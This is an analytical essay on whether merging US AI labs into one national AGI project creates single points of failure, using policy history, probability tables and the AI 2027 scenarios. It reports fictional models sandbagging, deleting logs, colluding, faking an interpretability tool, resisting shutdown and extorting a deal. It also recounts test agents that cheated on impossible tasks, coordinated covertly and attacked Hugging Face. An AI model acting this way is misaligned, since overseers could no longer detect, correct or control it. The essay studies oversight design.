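# Single points of failure in a consolidated national AGI project

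## One national AGI project and its four single points of failure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match or outdo people across the whole range of mental work. Several companies in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are competing to build it. Some writers on AI policy expect or want the government to end that competition and combine the companies' work. This *consolidated project* would be a single national effort, directed by the government, that holds the compute (computing power, mostly in specialised chips), staff and models of formerly rival AI laboratories.

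Debate about a consolidated national AGI project has mostly concerned China, espionage and the power of company executives, but the idea also raises an ordinary engineering question about single points of failure. A country with several laboratories has different families of models, training methods and people in charge. If one laboratory goes badly wrong, the others still exist. A consolidated project would have only one of each, so a single fault, theft or bad order could decide the outcome for everyone. However, having more laboratories also creates more places where a disaster can begin, and some disasters require a failure at only one of them.

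### How a merger might come about

The best-known account of such a project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the online essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, opinion in Washington shifts after a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself, or after the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the American laboratories. The leading laboratories then "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

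Aschenbrenner expected an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to outright nationalisation, and suggested a joint venture between cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government. He also wanted Congress involved, with the Senate confirming the project's key officials. He called his main claim a forecast rather than a recommendation, although he also argues in the same chapter that the government project is the only sane option.

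In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI its top recommendation, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defence would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top grade in the federal priority system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others.

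That recommendation does not require the companies to merge. The government could satisfy it by giving several rival firms large contracts and priority access to chips. People who discuss a "Manhattan Project for AGI" often confuse this kind of support with a merger. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea from Silicon Valley into the mainstream, cites the Commission's recommendation as one of many growing calls for deeper government involvement. The distinction matters a great deal for single points of failure, because parallel contracts would keep the rival laboratories in operation.

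If the companies refused to join, the government would need some power to make them. Officials have so far turned to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the Act's powers. The government can require a company to fill government orders first, and it routinely does so. It can also compel a company to accept a contract, and it can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Courts have hardly tested these wider powers, and presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. It is also unclear whether the Act lets the government demand a product that a company does not already make.

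A threat against Anthropic prompted that analysis. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms, which would have removed its bans on using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected at once. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported their statement, which warned that such a use would destroy the cross-party support on which the Act depends. By that Friday, according to a later analysis in the legal journal Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea. It instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government.

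So the episode produced no ruling on what the Act can compel, and a merger would rely on it for much more than Hegseth did. Rozenshtein found a demand that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards much harder to defend than a demand that it drop its contractual limits. An order to hand over models, staff and data centres to a new joint body would go further still. A government lawyer might stretch the word "facilities" to cover data centres, but it is hard to see which word would cover several hundred researchers. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that the Act would expire in December unless Congress acted.

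A weak legal case may still be enough to bring about a merger. Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth did not have to win in court, only to make the threat credible enough that the company changed its behaviour. Companies could likewise agree to merge under government pressure, which would fit the quotation marks around Aschenbrenner's "voluntarily". Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thought seizure unlikely in most democracies and described a slower route through equity stakes, procurement and export controls. He noted that OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. Small holdings like this would give the state a claim on several companies without merging them.

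### The reasons for merging, and the doubts

Supporters of a single national project give three main reasons for it. First, pooling compute would let one team use, in Aschenbrenner's words, "every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that AI systems run on), and so build a longer lead over China. Second, ending the domestic race would remove the pressure on each laboratory to cut corners before a competitor does, and a project with a comfortable lead could use some of that time for safety work. Third, Aschenbrenner argued that no private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, so the models need protection that only a state can give. He also argued on constitutional grounds that chief executives should not have sole command of what may become the most powerful weapon in existence.

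Each of these reasons has an answer, and the most careful collection of answers is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation Forethought offered as a rough note. On racing, Forethought argued that teams inside one project can race each other too, that regulation could slow rival companies without merging them, and that rivals have a motive to inspect each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. On compute, a merged American project might get ahead faster, but it might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and it could prompt China to merge its own laboratories, leaving the gap unchanged. On security, a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would attract earlier and heavier attacks.

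Forethought's best guess, held with great uncertainty, was that merging is "probably net bad" because it would put so much power in one place. It also concluded that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen. That seems right, but the note gives few numbers for these effects, so a reader who weighs them differently can reasonably reach the opposite answer.

### US policy in December 2026

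No merger has happened. On 3 December 2026, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. All six develop AI models, though Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and they attended as separate companies that had signed the same agreement.

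That agreement is the voluntary accord of late September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding". The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from hacking "technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The December meeting added deadlines. By 31 December 2026, the signatories are to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and each company will aim to have had its compliance reviewed by an independent board committee. These commitments assume that the companies remain separate, each with its own board and controls.

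Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Clayton is a lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, with no background in the technology industry, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) noted. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role. Its job is to coordinate what federal agencies do and how they deal with the companies. It will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

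A consolidated project would need much more than that: money from Congress, a legal basis and a transfer of control over models and machines. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the predictions in *Situational Awareness* against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true or were on course, but the political ones mostly had not. He found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act for such a project. He called that verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2027 and 2028. The appointment of an intelligence chief to lead AI policy brings the security services closer to the industry, which is the direction Aschenbrenner expected. But Clayton has so far spoken about staying ahead of China, and the public terms of his task include nothing about combining the companies.

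### Four things with no spare

A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail, because nothing else can do its work or contain the damage. A consolidated project would have four obvious candidates.

One single point of failure is the project's *model lineage*, a series of models in which each is built from its predecessors, trained on their output, or checked by them. AI developers increasingly use existing models to write the code, produce the training data and grade the answers for the next model. This saves a great deal of labour, but it can also pass defects from one model to the next. Suppose that a model is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject, and that it helps to train and test its successor. The successor may inherit those aims, and the misaligned model may have produced the test that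 should have revealed them.

The *training pipeline* is the data, environments, reward code and procedures that turn computing power into a finished model. Reward code scores a model's attempts during training, so that training can strengthen whatever scored well. A mistake in the pipeline affects every model that goes through it, including models with no common ancestor.

The *model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The *weight store* consists of the systems that the weights are kept on and loaded from. Backups protect the weights against fire or accidental deletion but not theft, and each extra copy gives a thief another target.

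The last candidate is the *chain of command*, the people who decide what to train, who gets access and when to switch a system off. A foolish or corrupt order can do harm without any technical fault, and so can the lack of an order when one is needed.

A private laboratory also mostly has only one of each of these four things. OpenAI's chain of command, for example, is a single point of failure for OpenAI. Rival laboratories protect the country as a whole in two ways. The first is *redundancy*, which means having more than one component able to do a job, so that the whole keeps working if one fails. If a fault forced OpenAI to withdraw its models, customers and the government could turn to Anthropic's or Google's. The second is the *cross-check*, in which people or systems independent of a group examine its models or decisions. Engineers at a competitor can run their own tests on a model.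 If they have access to its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, they can also look for signs of deceit that its makers missed or chose to ignore.

A backup helps only if it does not fail along with the original. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out nearly all of its emergency diesel generators. The generators were meant to back each other up, but most of them stood where the same wave could reach them. Engineers call the failure of several supposedly separate components from one shared cause a *common-cause failure*. AI laboratories could have the same problem if, for example, all the signatories of the September accord hired the same auditing firm. A blind spot in that firm's methods would then weaken safety monitoring at every company.

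### Three laboratories or one: the arithmetic

A small calculation with illustrative inputs makes the trade-off clearer. Nobody has measured the chance that an AI laboratory will fail catastrophically, so the figure of 0.1 was chosen only because it is easy to work with.

Suppose each of three laboratories has a 0.1 chance of a serious failure over some period, and their failures are independent. The chance that all three avoid failure is 0.9³ = 0.729, so the chance that at least one fails is 0.271. The chance that all three fail is 0.1³ = 0.001. For a single consolidated project with the same 0.1 chance of failure, both probabilities are 0.1, because there is only one project that can fail.

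Independence is a generous assumption. Nuclear-safety engineers relax it with a quantity written β, the *common-cause share*: the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from causes shared with the other components. If β = 0.5, half of each laboratory's 0.1 is a shared risk that strikes all three together, with probability 0.05, and the other half is a separate risk of 0.05 for each. At least one laboratory then fails unless the shared cause and all three separate causes stay away, which gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.95³, or about 0.185. All three fail if the shared cause strikes or, far less often, if three separate failures coincide: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05³, or about 0.05. (Shared and separate causes can overlap, so each laboratory's total comes to 0.0975 instead of exactly 0.1. The difference does not matter here.)

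| Arrangement | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| One consolidated project | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Three laboratories, β = 0 (independent) | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| Three laboratories, β = 0.1 | 0.254 | 0.011 |
| Three laboratories, β = 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.050 |
| Three laboratories, β = 1 (everything shared) | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Which column matters depends on the disaster. Three laboratories are much safer than one if the harm comes only when all of them have failed, for instance when the country has no trustworthy model left to defend its networks. They are nearly three times as risky as one if a single failure is enough, as when a thief publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

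The table also shows how quickly a shared cause of failure reduces the benefit of having spare laboratories. With β at only 0.1, the chance that all three fail is already ten times what it is when β is zero. At β = 0.5, three laboratories are only twice as safe as one, whereas three independent laboratories would be a hundred times as safe. A high β does help when one laboratory's failure is enough to cause the harm, because failures that happen together leave fewer separate occasions for it. Estimating β for real AI laboratories would require evidence beyond these calculations.

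Many real cases lie between the two columns, where one laboratory fails and the harm spreads unless someone else stops it in time. Let *c* be the share of such failures that the other laboratories catch. Three independent laboratories then let a failure through with probability 0.271 × (1 − *c*). This equals the 0.1 risk of a single unchecked project when 1 − *c* is about 0.37, so the country would do better with three laboratories only if they catch more than about 63% of each other's failures. The required share rises with the number of laboratories, from about 47% for two to 76% for five. It also rises if the consolidated project has competent inspectors of its own. If they catch half of its failures, its risk falls to 0.05, and three laboratories have to catch about 82% to match it.

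Laboratories that share a fault are badly placed to notice it in each other, so suppose they catch none of the shared failures. The shared part of the risk, 0.05 when β = 0.5, is then the same with one project or three, and it cancels out of the comparison. The break-even rate for the remaining failures stays at about 63%, but exceeding that rate reduces the risk by less. If rivals catch 90% of the failures that aren't shared, the risk falls from 0.1 to 0.027 when the laboratories are independent, but only to 0.064 when half of their risk is shared.

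All of these comparisons give the consolidated project the same 0.1 chance of failure as each of its rivals, but a merger would almost certainly change that number. State security and an end to commercial haste might lower it. The heavier attacks that Forethought expected might raise it, and so might the project's size, since more staff and buildings give an attacker more ways in. The table shows how much the number could change before the merger affects which option is safer. If one failure is enough and nobody catches it, the merged project could be up to 2.7 times as likely to fail as each independent rival without being the riskier option. If all the rivals have to fail, the merged project's chance of failure would need to be a hundredth of each rival's to match them if the laboratories are independent, but only half if β is 0.5. The case for merging is therefore far easier to make if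 rival laboratories already share most of their weaknesses.

The sums measure the number of failures but not the damage each one does. The failure of a project that holds the whole country's compute would probably do more damage than the failure of one of three laboratories.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several laboratories can do harm through sincere misjudgement as well as through accidents and thefts. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the mechanism in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several people or groups can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants the best for everyone and estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. The step happens if even one of them decides in favour, so the decision falls to whoever has the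 most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too high.

Suppose, using the numbers above, that releasing a certain model would be harmful and that each of three laboratories has a 0.1 chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is again 0.271, even if none of them is reckless or greedy. This chance grows with the number of laboratories and with their uncertainty. If each laboratory's error in estimating the harm follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is as large as the harm, a single laboratory wrongly thinks the model safe about 16% of the time, at least one of three does so about 40% of the time, and at least one of ten about 82%.

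A merger would remove the curse among the merged laboratories, because they would make one decision instead of three, but it would do nothing about a laboratory in another country. The single decision-maker would still have its own 0.1 chance of error, with no competitor whose refusal might have made it reconsider.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg looked for remedies that leave the separate parties in place. The parties can share their evidence before anyone acts. Each can discount its own optimism, because a party that is alone in favour of acting is probably wrong. Or they can agree to follow a common rule, such as a vote. In the example, if three independent laboratories release the model only when at least two judge it safe, the chance of a wrong release is 0.028, compared with 0.1 for a single project. Requiring all three to agree lowers that chance to 0.001, but any one laboratory can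 then block a release that would have done good, and the chance of that mistake rises to 0.271. Either rule works only if every laboratory obeys it, even when it is sure the others are wrong.

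## One model lineage: AI 2027 and its variant with rival laboratories

A model lineage can fail without any theft or bad order if one model goes wrong and then helps to build and test its successor. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how this could happen at OpenBrain, an invented American company whose models gradually take over the work of AI research. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the scenario was produced by a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In 2026 the nonprofit published a variant in which OpenBrain has two close competitors. Scenarios can't establish how likely such a failure is, but comparing these two helps to work out what a rival laboratory would need to catch a dangerous model.

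### How each model builds and checks the next

OpenBrain designs Agent-1 mainly to speed up AI research, and by January 2027 Agent-1 is helping to train Agent-2. OpenBrain never quite finishes training Agent-2, because it updates the weights every day with data that the previous day's version produced. By March, copies of Agent-2 fill three data centres and generate training data around the clock, while thousands more do research. Their work leads to Agent-3, a better programmer than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it.

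OpenBrain builds Agent-3 using two discoveries. The first is a training loop in which OpenBrain lets a model use far more computing power than usual on a problem, trains a new model to reach the best answers quickly, and repeats. The second replaces the written chain of thought with "neuralese", in which the model passes long lists of numbers back to itself instead of words. Neuralese could carry more than a thousand times as much information as text, but people cannot read it, so researchers who want to know what Agent-3 is thinking have to ask it for a summary or use crude tools that inspect its internal activity.

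Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. It starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then undergoes heavier training, in which copies of Agent-3 and of Agent-4 itself grade its work and behaviour. Those grades determine which habits the training strengthens. Agent-3's faults can therefore reach Agent-4 through its starting weights and its grades. Experiments on real models have since shown that traits can also pass through training data.

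Each model also helps monitor its more capable successor. Agent-2 helps people supervise Agent-3, whose output in a single day takes them several days to check. Agent-3 then tests Agent-4 and reviews every line of its code, but it can understand Agent-4's neuralese no better than people can understand Agent-3's.

### How Agent-4 goes wrong

OpenBrain's Spec is a written statement of the goals and rules its models should follow, but OpenBrain cannot look inside a model to confirm that it has adopted them. *AI 2027* gives a step-by-step guess, which it labels as speculation, at what happens instead.

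Alignment training first gives Agent-3 the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, but further training on long, difficult tasks weakens that character. Agent-3 comes to define honesty so narrowly that a convenient phrase no longer counts as a lie, and it learns that lying is acceptable when a task requires it. It first gathers information and resources to be more helpful. But reasoning through that justification every time uses computing power, so training gradually removes the reasoning, and Agent-3 ends up pursuing information and resources for their own sake.

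The training can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer, and elsewhere it rewards the appearance of honesty. OpenBrain detects fewer lies, which could mean that Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

Agent-3 is not plotting against anyone, and its copies make some effort to align Agent-4 with the Spec. But they can't tell success from failure any better than OpenBrain's staff can, and the people in charge are unwilling to give up much performance for safety. Agent-4 ends up with a mix of drives that roughly amount to continuing AI research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. Unlike Agent-3, it understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's. It holds back on the alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. So a lineage could turn hostile even if none of its earlier models were hostile.

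### What the oversight committee knows

The first warning sign is that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to them, which suggests that Agent-4 had been trying to do those tasks badly. Probes for signs of deception in its internal activity also keep going off, sometimes when Agent-4 has no obvious reason to be thinking about deception or takeover. In separate trials, researchers deliberately misalign models and find that OpenBrain's methods can neither remove nor reliably detect the misalignment.

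A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their colleagues point out that DeepCent, the leading Chinese project, is only two months behind. They also argue that the probes are prone to false alarms, and that Agent-4 could do little harm on secure machines with Agent-3 watching it. But Agent-4 already handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and is much cleverer than its monitors.

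All the evidence before the committee comes from OpenBrain's own staff and models. Nobody can compare it with a second opinion from an equally capable model.

### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that silence the warnings, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. When OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027, it assigns Agents 2, 3 and 4 to monitor the new model, but Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading models' thoughts, which passes every test and falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, persuade their governments to replace them both with a jointly designed model called Consensus-1. Consensus-1 secretly serves the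 two models that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

The slowdown ending begins with a six-to-four vote the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies had been using to communicate, so the copies have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times as much expertise as before. The researchers isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask them all the same questions. The copies contradict each other, and the researchers discover that Agent-4 had been hiding advances in reading models' internal reasoning so that it could use them on its successor.

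OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1 on the basic training it had given Agent-2. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so people can see what it is planning. By trying many training methods and reading the results, OpenBrain develops Safer-2, which is aligned.

The single fault becomes decisive when Agent-4 gets to design Agent-5. Before that, OpenBrain can still return to older models that are weaker but less dangerous, as it does in the slowdown ending. Once Agent-5 is running, the only models that understand it well enough to judge it are on its side. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027, a month later, as probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control. The committee is also a single point of failure, since two members changing sides would have reversed either vote.

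### Where the rivals were

OpenBrain has American competitors throughout the race ending, three to nine months behind it. In July 2027 they release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, see that they are losing, and ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down. The president takes OpenBrain's side. By September OpenBrain is making a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, and a competitor six months behind cannot understand Agent-4. Even Agent-3, which is one generation older and has full access, cannot follow it. The country has several laboratories but only one lineage at the frontier, so it is no better protected against this kind of failure than it would be with a consolidated project.

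The slowdown ending includes a merger and people stay in control, but the merger plays no part in finding the fault. Outside researchers join OpenBrain in October 2027, before it shuts Agent-4 down, and the merger follows in November. The president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain had lost its lead over DeepCent by stopping to train a safer model, and the merger gives it five times DeepCent's compute, which allows it to move ahead again. This is a point in favour of consolidation, but a project that had already hired most of the country's alignment experts would have fewer outsiders to call in.

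After the merger, OpenBrain depends on one model lineage again. Safer-3 designs Safer-4, which is far more intelligent than any human, and AI models write most of the tests and arguments for its safety. The alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late. Some members beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain carries on. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned because AI 2027 writes it that way. If it had been misaligned, it is hard to see what in the merged project would have caught the problem.

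In the scenario AI 2027, China has by 2027 merged its best AI researchers and nearly all its AI compute into DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that centralisation gave DeepCent tighter security sooner but also "more risks from a single point of failure", so it added internal checks. The footnote is about sabotage, and the checks do not prevent misalignment. Short of time and expertise, DeepCent adopts one alignment method that looks workable to everyone present. Its next model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned, but DeepCent's leaders believe tests that wrongly indicate it is aligned.

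### Two rivals one month behind

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain enters 2027 only a month ahead of two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The other main change from *AI 2027* is that Agent-4 fights back when it faces shutdown.

Competition makes matters worse at first. Under pressure to earn money, the companies rush out new models, and NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check from a hospital's medication software, killing four patients. The deaths alarm the public, and Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their leading models for testing. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, while Elaris devotes 7% and OpenBrain 3%. Elaris also keeps its models' reasoning readable for longer than the others, and adopts neuralese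 only once it can use NeuroMorph's research to train it without the bad behaviour Elaris had seen earlier. The resulting model, Elara-3, is mostly aligned.

In September, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its plans, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. DeepCent tells its own model, Deep-1, to study the stolen copy. Deep-1 is a retrained version of Agent-2, which China had stolen earlier, and it is also misaligned. Deep-1 makes a deal with Agent-4, which shares its research insights and makes Deep-1 much more capable. Neither model tells the people at DeepCent what has happened.

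Elara-3 exposes Agent-4, though with difficulty. After the misalignment memo leaks, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. The Department of Energy isolates copies of both models from the rest to prevent collusion, and gives them each other's memories and logs. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has already deleted the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it points out everything suspicious in Elara-3's record. The human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway, because Agent-4 is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

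That decision is easier than the one in *AI 2027*, because the government still has a strong model after the shutdown. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. The country still ends up with a consolidated project, but the government was able to choose between two lineages and build on the one that did better in testing.

Agent-4 is caught too late to be contained, because copies have already left the country. It publishes its weights online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept. By December, Agent-4 and DeepCent's model, now called Deep-2, have access to weapons, but they estimate only about a 10% chance of taking over the world. They contact Elara-3 and propose to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 negotiates and tells the White House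 everything, and the White House accepts. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The three models design a new model, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement.

### What makes a rival a real check

Across the two scenarios, several models or laboratories are in a position to expose a misaligned model, and most of them fail.

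| Possible check | What it has | What it lacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 on Agent-4 | Full access | Equal ability, separate lineage | Warning signs, no proof |
| Trailing US laboratories on Agent-4 | Separate lineages | Equal ability, access | No effect |
| DeepCent-2 on Agent-5 | Different goals, a correct guess at Agent-5's plans | Any reason to tell people | Secret deal |
| Safer-4 on DeepCent-2 | Greater ability, alignment | Access to the weights | Strong suspicion, no proof |
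| Deep-1 on Agent-4 | The full weights | Alignment, equal ability, a reason to refuse a deal | Secret alliance |
| Elara-3 on Agent-4 | Similar ability, alignment, memories and logs | Complete logs | Shutdown order, after copies had escaped |

A rival first needs nearly equal capability, and its lag in months is a poor measure of that. When AI does the research at Agent-4's speed, a one-month lag equals about four years of progress at the ordinary human pace. Elaris starts 2027 a month behind and falls further back over the summer. By October, Elara-3 still understands enough to reach the right answer but struggles to prove it against a cleverer opponent.

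A rival model used as a check must also have different faults from the model it judges. Agent-3 is a poor judge of Agent-4 partly because Agent-4 began as a copy of it and went through similar training. Separate development makes shared blind spots less likely but does not make a model trustworthy. DeepCent-2 has different goals from Agent-5 and recognises what Agent-5 is doing, but helps it. At least one of the rivals therefore has to report honestly what it finds.

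Access to evidence is the condition that governments could most easily arrange in advance. Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is misaligned, and American diplomats offer to prove it if China will share the weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. It agrees to run tests that Safer-4 designed, but has its own older models carry them out. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it sabotaged the tests. Elara-3 gets access through an executive order, but only after Agent-4 has edited the logs. A rival laboratory would therefore need records that the suspect model cannot alter, and someone would have to start keeping them before anyone suspected the model.

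Finally, the rival must have no good reason to make a deal. Deep-1 and Agent-4 each expect to end up powerless if they stay apart, so they cooperate. Elara-3 has the American government and its compute behind it, and during the tests it gains nothing by protecting Agent-4. But by December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 can threaten enormous destruction, and even an aligned model prefers to settle. A rival's independence may last only while the misaligned model is weak. Human rivals can make deals too. In the slowdown ending, the heads of the other American companies distrust OpenBrain's safety record but support the merger in return for places in the merged project.

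These conditions make it harder for three independent laboratories to catch about 63% of each other's failures, the break-even rate above which they do better than one unchecked project. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, and that a rival meeting all four always catches the fault in time. A single rival would then catch it about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If there are two rivals and they meet the conditions independently of each other, at least one would catch it about 65% of the time, just above the break-even rate. If each condition holds only 70% of the time, that chance drops to about 42%.

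### How far to trust the scenarios

Neither scenario can supply real values for those percentages. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, but it presents its story as one of many possible futures. At publication, 2027 was its single most likely year for AGI, although its median estimates were later. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, similarly uses AI scenarios to clarify assumptions rather than to predict one outcome. *AI 2027* also does not present its slowdown ending as a recommendation. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence to 2040.

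The comparison between the two scenarios also doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry, because the 2026 author added close competitors and a more combative Agent-4 but also made alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. He admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of his team. In his commentary for the AI Futures Project, he says the effect of having more varieties of model is uncertain, since it makes both an aligned and a misaligned AGI more likely to appear.

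One criticism of AI 2027 is that Agent-4 is too passive. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly anticipated this in a footnote, arguing that an escape attempt would probably do Agent-4 more harm than good, but they gave several reasons why they might be wrong. Commenting on the 2026 scenario, Kokotajlo conceded that the slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". This weakens the ending's encouraging lesson about outside researchers, who had time to question Agent-4 only because it did not try to escape. AI 2027 also says it is very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4.

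Kokotajlo found the events of the 2026 scenario a little too fast and too optimistic, but took them seriously because similar things often happen in his group's tabletop exercises. The same group designs both the exercises and the scenarios, so this is weak support. In all three endings, rival models agree to create Consensus-1, but the endings aren't independent evidence either, because the 2026 author says he took that idea from AI 2027. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty that served many nations, but both ran into problems. He isn't sure whether the resemblance reflects something real or just a lack of imagination.

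Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project site also doubted the final deal. One pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to convince Elara-3 of their destructive power while keeping their weapons secret. The author's commentary addresses a different problem, how the models could trust each other to keep a bargain. If the objection is right, misaligned models would find it harder to extort a deal, and an aligned rival would be a better check than the scenario suggests. The same reader asked why other governments would sign the treaty. The author answers in the commentary that their leaders think the treaty is narrower than it is, the AIs can easily fool them, and the main alternative is war.

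Another reader thought Washington would never destroy a weapon as powerful as Agent-4, and would instead announce a shutdown while secretly keeping the weights for cyberattacks. The author had already listed a more competent government among his assumptions. If that assumption fails, the government will keep the dangerous model running even after a warning from a rival that meets all four conditions.

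## Many copies of one model: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In the AI 2027 scenarios, a misaligned model is dangerous partly because thousands of its copies work together. Something similar happened in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents at OpenAI, nearly all of them copies of one model, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart from each other and from the internet.

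The two main accounts of the intrusion, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both came out on 26 August. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The two accounts corroborate each other less than they seem to, because OpenAI drew on the investigators' findings for its own report, which they did not see before publication and had no remit to check.

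### The test and the attack

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and let some run for days.

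Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw in each one could not be used to get the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30–40%, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They all used the same internal server to install software, and on the evening of 8 July one of them found that it could leave messages there for the others. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had used it, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

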